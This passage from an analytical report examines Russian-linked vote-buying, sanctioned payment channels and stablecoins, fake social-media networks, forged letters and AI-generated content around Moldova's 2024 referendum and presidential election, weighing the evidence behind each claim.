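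Pay varied widely around the averages. *Coruperea electorală este atac la democrație și la statul de drept* (2024), a General Police Inspectorate (IGP) statement of 26 October, lists 130 territorial leaders, 1,927 people responsible for polling stations and over 50,000 activists in the network. The 1,927 belonged to the network and were not election officials, although ODIHR's summary calls them "poll workers". Another 80,000 ordinary people received 800 to 1,500 lei ($45 to $84) to follow instructions in the elections. In a 2025 interview with Moldpres, the state news agency, Cernăuțeanu put the price of a vote in 2024 at about 5,000 roubles, or roughly 900 lei, within that range.

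These rates do not account for all the money. If 50,000 activists each earned 5,000 lei over the two months and 80,000 others each got 1,500, the total would be about $21 million. The rest may have gone to local leaders, bonuses and protests, or the network may have paid ordinary members more than once.

Sandu said that criminal groups had tried to buy 300,000 votes, and the SIS describes that number as the network's goal, so it is not a count of votes the network bought. The police predicted that well over 300,000 people would turn out to be involved, partly because recipients shared money with their families. No published investigation has confirmed that prediction.

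Recean's estimate seems to cover the whole Russian operation, not only payments to voters. Sandu told the European Parliament that Russia had spent the equivalent of 1% of Moldova's GDP, or about €170 million, to influence the 2024 elections. She listed smuggled cash, shell companies, prepaid cards and cryptocurrency among the channels. Neither estimate came with a public breakdown that outsiders could check, so the $39 million is the better figure for documented bank transfers.

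### Whether paid voters did as they were told

The 138,000 recipients equal about 9% of the people who voted in the referendum. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, writes that the network "bribed at least 138,000 voters". A transfer does not show that the recipient voted "no". Some recipients may not have voted, and at least two of the accounts belonged to characters that *Ziarul de Gardă* had invented.

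The network was better at checking turnout than votes. Ana Ivanovna asked her activists how many supporters had voted, but had to take their word for how those supporters voted. Some voters may have photographed their ballots as proof. Moldpres' *Promo-LEX observers detect infringement of secrete of vote, attempt of bribing* lists ballot photography among the most frequent problems in the 778 incidents that domestic observers recorded on 20 October, though people also photograph ballots to show their friends. ODIHR reported only isolated cases in which observers saw someone tracking voters.

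The presidential result gives a rough idea of how many paid recipients followed orders. Furtună won 4.45%, or about 69,000 votes. Even if all of them came from recipients, half of the 138,000 people paid did not vote for her. However, the order to vote for her came very late and may not have reached everyone, and other organisers accepted any candidate except Sandu.

Recruits probably followed instructions more often in the referendum, where the instruction stayed the same for months and matched what many of them already wanted. The network recruited heavily among people who already disliked the EU or Sandu, which makes the effect of the money harder to measure. Paying someone 1,000 lei did not change the result if they would have voted "no" anyway, but payments could still have mattered by bringing out people who would otherwise have stayed home.

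If the money turned just 4% of the 138,000 recipients from "yes" to "no", it cut the lead of "yes" by about 11,000 votes, roughly the size of its final lead. An effect of that size is plausible, but there is no survey of recipients or comparison of similar villages that could confirm it.

### Shor's defence, fines and sanctions

Shor denies wrongdoing (Dysa, 2024, *Moldova police say businessman Shor channelled $24 million to pay off voters*, Reuters). He said publicly that he was hiring people to campaign, and the chatbot gave the same explanation. Evrazia says it promotes cooperation between post-Soviet countries.

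Activists handed out leaflets, attended meetings and wrote posts, which gives some support to the argument that the payments were for campaign work. But that argument does not explain the payments to ordinary supporters, who also received voting instructions. The activists' work was also part of a foreign-funded campaign by an unregistered bloc.

The authorities were slow to act on what they knew. On 7 October the commission said it could do nothing about the police's 3 October announcement because the police had not sent it names or concrete evidence of illegal financing. The police said several candidates had foreign support but did not name them before the first round.

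Enforcement increased between the rounds. On 23 October officers seized about 175,000 lei that a coordinator had meant to distribute to more than 330 people in 19 localities, about 530 lei each, according to IGP (2024). On 1 November they carried out over 60 searches and detained four people, according to IGP's *Peste 60 de percheziții efectuate și 4 persoane reținute* (2024). Some of the evidence came from people who had accepted money and were now cooperating.

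Selling a vote carried a fine of up to 37,500 lei (about $2,100), but people who cooperated with the police faced no penalty. By late October police had fined about 500 people, fewer than one in 250 of the payment recipients they had counted, so the risk of punishment before the runoff was small.

The United States sanctioned Evrazia and Parutenco on 13 September for moving vote-buying money into Moldova under the guise of humanitarian aid, and the EU also imposed sanctions before the first round. The payments continued despite these measures. Evrazia was based in Russia, and Promsvyazbank had been under Western sanctions since February 2022 but could still open accounts for Moldovans.

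### A7 and the move to cryptocurrency

In October 2024, journalists at the investigative outlet RISE Moldova found that Shor had registered a new group of companies in Russia. The main one, A7, moves money across borders for Russian clients who cannot use the normal banking system because of sanctions. Shor owns 51% of A7 and Promsvyazbank owns 49%, according to *The Financial Architecture of Election Interference* (Smith, 2026), a report produced with WatchDog.md.

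Britain sanctioned A7 in May 2025, followed by the EU in July and the United States in August. According to Reuters' *EU-sanctioned Russian payments firm A7 tells clients not to worry* (2025), the EU's reason was that A7 had transferred money to Moldovan voters to influence the 2024 votes. This is possible, but A7 could have handled only a small part of the scheme, because it did not exist until October 2024 and the network had been paying people for months by then.

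In January 2025, A7 launched its best-known product, A7A5. It is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, in this case to the rouble. People use it mainly to buy USDT, a far more widely accepted coin tied to the dollar. The company behind USDT can freeze a user's holdings, so people under sanctions keep their money in A7A5 and switch to USDT only to make a payment.

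The blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated that A7A5 transactions totaled about $100 billion in 2025, but this figure is a poor measure of spending on Moldova. *The A7 Leaks*, by TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, found that roughly $35 billion of a reported $166 billion came from circular transfers by A7 and related Russian businesses.

Smith found no evidence that the network paid Moldovan activists in A7A5. He says it used Promsvyazbank accounts and smuggled cash in 2024 and had added USDT and other established coins by 2025, when *Ziarul de Gardă* infiltrated the network again and received payment in cryptocurrency. The change was probably more gradual than this suggests, since in 2024 the SIS had already documented people buying USDT with Russian cards and selling it to get money onto Moldovan cards.

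The network's known cryptocurrency holdings also date from after the referendum. In October 2025 Sandu said that anti-corruption investigators had found a single wallet with over €100 million for troll farms, fake media, protests and vote-buying. Rowley, Rosca and Zamosteanu describe what is probably the same fund in *UK helped detect Russian tycoon's $107M crypto war chest* and tie it to the parliamentary elections of September 2025. A joint Moldovan and British operation exposed the fund, and prosecutors are using the evidence in at least four cases.

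The people behind the A7A5 coin deny any continuing connection with Shor or A7. *A7A5*, a study by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, found that the coin, A7 and Shor's earlier political projects shared digital infrastructure. Shor may have other funders too. In June 2026, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Firms linked to Roman Abramovich revealed to be funding fugitive Moldovan fraudster* reported that entities linked to two Russian oligarchs, Abramovich and Arkady Rotenberg, were funding his political operations.

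## Fake pages, Telegram and TikTok networks, and forged letters

Known Facebook advertising for Shor cost about €470,000 over almost two years, a little over 1% of what police say his network sent to Moldovans in two months. Other operations, some with no proven link to him, used invented news brands, Telegram channels and forged official letters. Much of this work was automated, with software creating accounts or copying messages in bulk. Such automation differs from generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

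### Facebook advertising for Shor

Until October 2022 Shor advertised from his own Facebook page and his party's. After the US sanctions that month, his page spent another €14,000 on advertisements and then stopped, and very similar ones began to appear on anonymous pages. Atanasova and Rusu searched Meta's Ad Library for phrases from the old advertisements. Most of the results named Shor in Romanian and Russian, so they searched for his name too. By March 2024 they had found over 800 advertisements on more than 150 pages.

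They probably missed some advertisements, because they searched mainly when their Moldovan partners noticed a burst of activity, and Meta may have deleted others before they could record them.

The advertisements cost €190,000 to €300,000 in total, based on the Ad Library's price ranges. That is between about 16% and almost a quarter of all spending on political advertising on Facebook in Moldova since August 2020, although they made up fewer than 2% of the advertisements. They had 175 million impressions, an average of one every four days for each Facebook user in Moldova over 18 months.

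More than 60% of the pages came from a stock created in bulk, mostly in March and April 2023. Each had a photograph of a woman or girl, often copied from a dating site, and a name made of three random phrases. Before a page started advertising, its operators renamed it something like "Moldova 24/7" and added a picture of the flag and an address in Chisinau. They also used older pages, some of them hacked. One had belonged to a pastry shop in Barcelona and still had its photographs of cakes when it began advertising Shor in Russian.

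Atanasova and Rusu documented 21,700 pages and estimate that there were about 340,000 in total. They multiplied the 16,200 possible names by 21, the typical number of pages that shared a name. This assumes that the makers used every possible name, but the researchers had found only 346 of them.

In *Russia and Ilan Shor*, a later WatchDog.md study, Rusu, Muravschi and Curararu (2025) write that the Kremlin built the network. The other advertising on these pages makes that less certain. Of the 5,790 ads that Atanasova and Rusu examined, only 77 were political and unrelated to Shor. Most of the rest promoted scams, such as dubious medical supplements and investment schemes. A commercial supplier who sold pages to anyone would produce the same mix of ads.

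The €470,000 figure comes from Rusu and colleagues, who counted 1,407 advertisements costing €469,990 between 26 October 2022 and 1 September 2024. The total is probably another sum of upper limits rather than an exact amount. It leaves out advertisements that ran without a political label, which the Ad Library does not record.

By 2024 the fake pages were harder to recognise. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook ad campaign spreads anti-EU messages* (2024) describes 36 pages that published ordinary news and put political messages only in their advertisements. The pages spent over €33,000 in the three months to 25 May, and Meta removed them after DFRLab's investigation.

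Spending then increased. Meta blocked 22 similar pages between 8 September and 7 October, and these had spent €36,500 in that month, according to DFRLab. DFRLab found ten more, two of which advertised Shor's "STOP UE" chatbot. Their video showed young people in motion and invited viewers to join "an important change", and the link opened the bot in Telegram.

Meta should have found the earlier advertisements easily. About 40% showed recordings of Shor's face, and US sanctions barred the company from doing business with him. Yet by December 2023 Meta had removed only 14 of the pages for their political advertisements. Most of the others disappeared after the magazine WIRED asked about them in January 2024.

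The campaign made little use of generative AI. Apart from the Sandu deepfakes, Atanasova and Rusu mention a series of AI-generated cartoons from December 2023 that mocked the EU. Most advertisements used photographs or genuine recordings of Shor.

The advertisements clearly served Shor, but nobody has traced the money to him. The evidence that his party organised online commenters is more direct. *Ziarul de Gardă* obtained data from a phone that had belonged to the president of Orhei district. In a chat on the phone, party members shared a document called "The Orhei Couch Troops Organization", which they described as a list of people who comment online.

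### The "No EU" concert and the fake news brands

In September 2024, posters at bus stops in Chisinau advertised a concert by the Ukrainian singer Anastasia Prikhodko under the title "NU EC Yes". "Nu" is Romanian for "no", and "EC" is the Russian and Ukrainian abbreviation for the EU, so people could read it as "No EU". Prikhodko supports Ukraine's army but opposes the country's accession to the EU.

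DFRLab's *Mysterious cross-border influence campaign sparks election controversy in Moldova* (2024) found few signs of a serious attempt to sell tickets. The organisers named two different venues, and only three accounts responded to the Facebook invitation. On 23 September, pro-Russian Telegram channels reported that the authorities had banned the concert. Prikhodko's team denied this and said she had cancelled it herself. The concert's Facebook page still paid to promote a post on 6 October that said the concert had been banned because of her views on the EU, so the organisers may have been more interested in spreading a story about censorship than in holding a concert.

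A page called "Yes NU EC" spread the same story to 116,000 followers. It had six administrators in Ukraine and described itself as being about Ukraine's and Moldova's path to the EU, but some of its posts argued against membership. Fake accounts, at least some with stolen photographs, gave it good reviews. DFRLab suspects that the operators wanted Moldovans to blame Ukraine, but it could not identify them. None of the methods in its account of the campaign required AI. In an interview with The New York Times, police chief Viorel Cernăuțeanu blamed Shor for the posters. He cited evidence about who had commissioned them but did not share it.

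On 11 October Meta announced that it had removed seven Facebook accounts, 23 pages, one group and 20 Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. According to Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* (2024), they promoted about a dozen invented Russian-language news brands, including "Moldovan Mole" and "Gagauzia on Air". The operators rewrote summaries from a real news site, Point.md, with a pro-Russian slant. They also offered money, food and concert tickets to people who followed them or painted the brands' names as graffiti.

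Meta traced the network to people from Russia and Moldova working in Transnistria. Some of them ran a business selling fake likes and followers, which probably explains why about 335,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts but the vast majority were outside Moldova. Only 4,200 accounts followed its Facebook pages. The network spent about $4,000 on advertising.

Meta's attribution is firmer than outside researchers can usually manage, because Meta has account data that they cannot see. But it does not show who ordered the work, and only a small fraction of the posts mentioned Shor. Some profile photos probably came from generative adversarial networks, a type of AI that can produce faces of people who do not exist. Meta reported no AI-generated articles or videos.

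The New York Times wrote that the blocked accounts included one that had promoted Prikhodko's concert, but Meta probably blocked that account separately from this network. Meta's statement does not mention the concert and dates the disruption to early in the third quarter, around July. The concert's page did not exist until 11 September and was still advertising in October.

Bought followers also inflated the follower count of "Moldavian Calendar", a supposed news page with administrators in Thailand and Russia. DFRLab's *Vietnamese Bots Boost Pro-Kremlin Channels Meddling in Moldovan Elections* (2025) examined 2,896 of the page's 31,500 Facebook followers. Software classified 43% of their usernames as Vietnamese and 2% as Romanian.

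### Telegram, comment bots and TikTok

In May 2024 someone created 39 Telegram channels named after Moldovan localities, including some in Gagauzia and Transnistria. Each posed as a local channel. They posted greetings with pictures of cute animals every morning and evening, and in between they posted local news, attacks on Sandu and praise for Shor.

DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova's local political discourse* analysed over 56,000 messages and found strong evidence of automation. Nearly 12,000 posts were synchronised to the second. Messages from the main Chisinau channel reappeared 38 times, once for each of the other channels in the network.

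DFRLab also found that the profile pictures were AI-generated and thought it likely that a language model had translated the posts from Russian into Romanian. The evidence for a language model is weaker. The Romanian text mixed formal and informal address, used the wrong gender and copied Russian syntax, and one post was still in Russian, but older translation software makes such mistakes too. Identical errors on many channels show only that the network copied one translation across them.

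An analytics service listed the channels' location as Russia. The channels promoted "Salut", a website with dossiers on Moldovan politicians and judges. The site's domain registration led to a company in Moscow. The main evidence linking the channels to Shor is their support for him. The 39 channels had about 17,000 subscribers in total, an average of about 440 each.

A different network commented on other people's posts, each time linking to "Forbidden Channel", a Telegram channel that opened on 13 October 2024, a week before the referendum. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025) counted 15,284 comments from 4,484 accounts by March 2025. Of these accounts, 4,338 were on Facebook, where most posted a single comment. The 146 Telegram accounts produced 60% of the comments, an average of 63 each, and one posted 192 times a day.

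The accounts reused at least twelve message templates. The most common, which urged people to "stop Maia Sandu", appeared word for word 95 times. A simple script can do this kind of copying, and DFRLab did not report any use of generative AI. The most frequent hashtag, "#ilanshor", shows whom the comments promoted but does not establish who ran the accounts.

Most of this activity came too late to affect the referendum, peaking in December during an energy crisis. Some comments claimed that the election commission had falsified the referendum votes of 40,000 citizens, or that the diaspora "from the east" had lost its right to vote. DFRLab does not say how many of these comments appeared between the two rounds.

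On the eve of the referendum, the Romanian civic group Funky Citizens reported that Tudor Șoilița, an activist in Shor's group, was accusing the government of planning to falsify the result. According to Rusu and colleagues, an anonymous Facebook page ran paid ads for a video in which he said the ruling party would use postal voting to commit the fraud.

Șoilița and several other activists posted under their own names, so removing fake accounts would not have silenced them. A WhatsApp message from Indonesian numbers also urged people to "keep Moldova" and asked, among other questions, why Britain had left the EU if membership was so good.

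Valeriu Pașa, the head of WatchDog.md, said that the same Telegram channels had three to four times as many manipulative posts about the EU as a year earlier. The journalist Victoria Dodon, in *Moldova*, also quotes him as arguing that disinformation kept some supporters of membership from voting. In polls, 63% supported joining, but only 54% planned to vote "yes". Disinformation may explain part of the gap, but some supporters stay at home in any vote.

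TikTok's reported removals for Moldova that autumn were small. In September 2024 the company acted worldwide against a network linked to Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. In November it removed 11 more accounts targeting Romania and Moldova that it associated with Sputnik, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok reports on intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*. TikTok (2024) also reported a network of 68 accounts run from Moldova, but they focused on Romanian politics and had two followers.

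Low removal counts do not prove that little was happening. TikTok (2025) reported that it disrupted five networks aimed at Moldovans in August and September 2025, with at least 7,593 accounts. The increase could reflect closer scrutiny as well as more activity.

### Forged letters and "Nu Acum"

In the six weeks before the referendum, forged letters and orders reached officials, schools and companies, mostly by email. DFRLab documented six:

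| Date in 2024 | Supposed author | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Ministry of Labour | Migrants must make up at least 30% of an employer's staff |
| 24 September | Ministry of Education | Universities must teach extra sex education and create shared bathrooms |
| 26 September | European Commission | The EU has refused financial help for agriculture |
| 2 October | Ministry of Environment | Moldova will build incinerators for Romanian and Ukrainian waste |
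| 4 October | EU Partnership Mission | Men aged 18 to 45 must join an EU corps and go to Ukraine |
| 8 October | Ministry of Culture | Employers must give paid leave for an "LGBT festival" |

Most of the forged letters went to people who might plausibly receive them. The letter about agriculture went to civil servants in the agriculture ministry, and the one about incinerators went to town halls. The supposed senders denied writing any of them. Anyone with a copied letterhead and a word processor could have made the letters. A language model could have drafted the text, but no one has published evidence that one did.

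DFRLab found that the letters served the same aims as the Victory Bloc but knew of no public evidence connecting the two. The letters also echoed Russian officials. In September, Maria Zakharova of the Russian foreign ministry told two politicians close to Shor that Europeans would come to turn Moldovan boys into girls and girls into boys. But this had been a common theme in Russian propaganda for years, so the similarity does little to identify the forgers.

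"Nu Acum" ("Not Now") campaigned openly for a "no" vote. It recruited volunteers through its website, nuacum.eu, and advertised on YouTube and pro-Russian websites. DFRLab calls nuacum.eu a hub for disinformation but does not say who ran it, and reports no use of AI.

On 25 September the SIS asked internet providers to block the site. Meta blocked the campaign's Facebook and Instagram pages, and X banned its account. The campaign continued on Telegram, much as banned television channels and websites had earlier moved to social media. Moldovan law enforcement asked Telegram for the phone numbers and IP addresses behind the Victory Bloc's blocked chatbots. US Senator Benjamin Cardin urged Meta and Alphabet, the owner of Google and YouTube, to enforce their rules on disinformation.

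ODIHR noted a concern that such restrictions had narrowed the space for opinion. "Nu Acum" is harder to judge than the forged letters or fake accounts, which deceived people about who was speaking. The site carried manipulative material, but opposing EU membership was a legitimate position in the referendum. The authorities had a clear legal basis for taking down the concert posters, since only registered organisations could campaign. Blocking a whole website at an intelligence service's request was more serious, and it had limited effect while the same material stayed on Telegram. It also gave some support to the concert campaign's and the Kremlin's charge of censorship.

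### Paid posters and AI videos after the votes

DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025), which builds on undercover investigations by the BBC and *Ziarul de Gardă*, describes a network that started in autumn 2024 and depended more on paid people than on bots. Russian-speaking "curators" assigned posts through Telegram, held a call at 8 pm every day and used a bot to collect the links that determined each person's pay. Recruits had to personalise the text but copy the hashtags exactly. In December 2024 the curators promised an iPhone for the most-viewed posts in a New Year dance campaign.

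DFRLab connected 253 accounts to the network. By September 2025, they had published 28,708 posts and drawn 55 million views. When the election commission refused to register parties linked to Shor that year, the curators told some recruits to delete traces of the Victory Bloc and then promote Moldova Mare, the party of Victoria Furtună, whom Shor's network had backed for president.

DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) found that the network also used AI-generated profile pictures and artificial presenters made with commercial tools, alongside stock footage.

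In early 2026, at least 25 TikTok accounts used AI-generated videos of angry crowds to call for a protest on 25 March, but no protest took place. Most of the protest videos had no AI label. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* found that local influencers repeated the call and that some videos had hundreds of thousands of views.

Russian state media have also used AI. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used the company's AI model, Claude, to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti published them. Other outlets repeated them, which made a single story seem independently confirmed.

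The editor also spread false claims about Sandu before the September 2025 elections, but Anthropic, which banned the account, does not connect the case to the 2024 votes. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output had only about 2,000 views, though RIA Novosti gave the editor an established audience, which the fake news brands of 2024 lacked.
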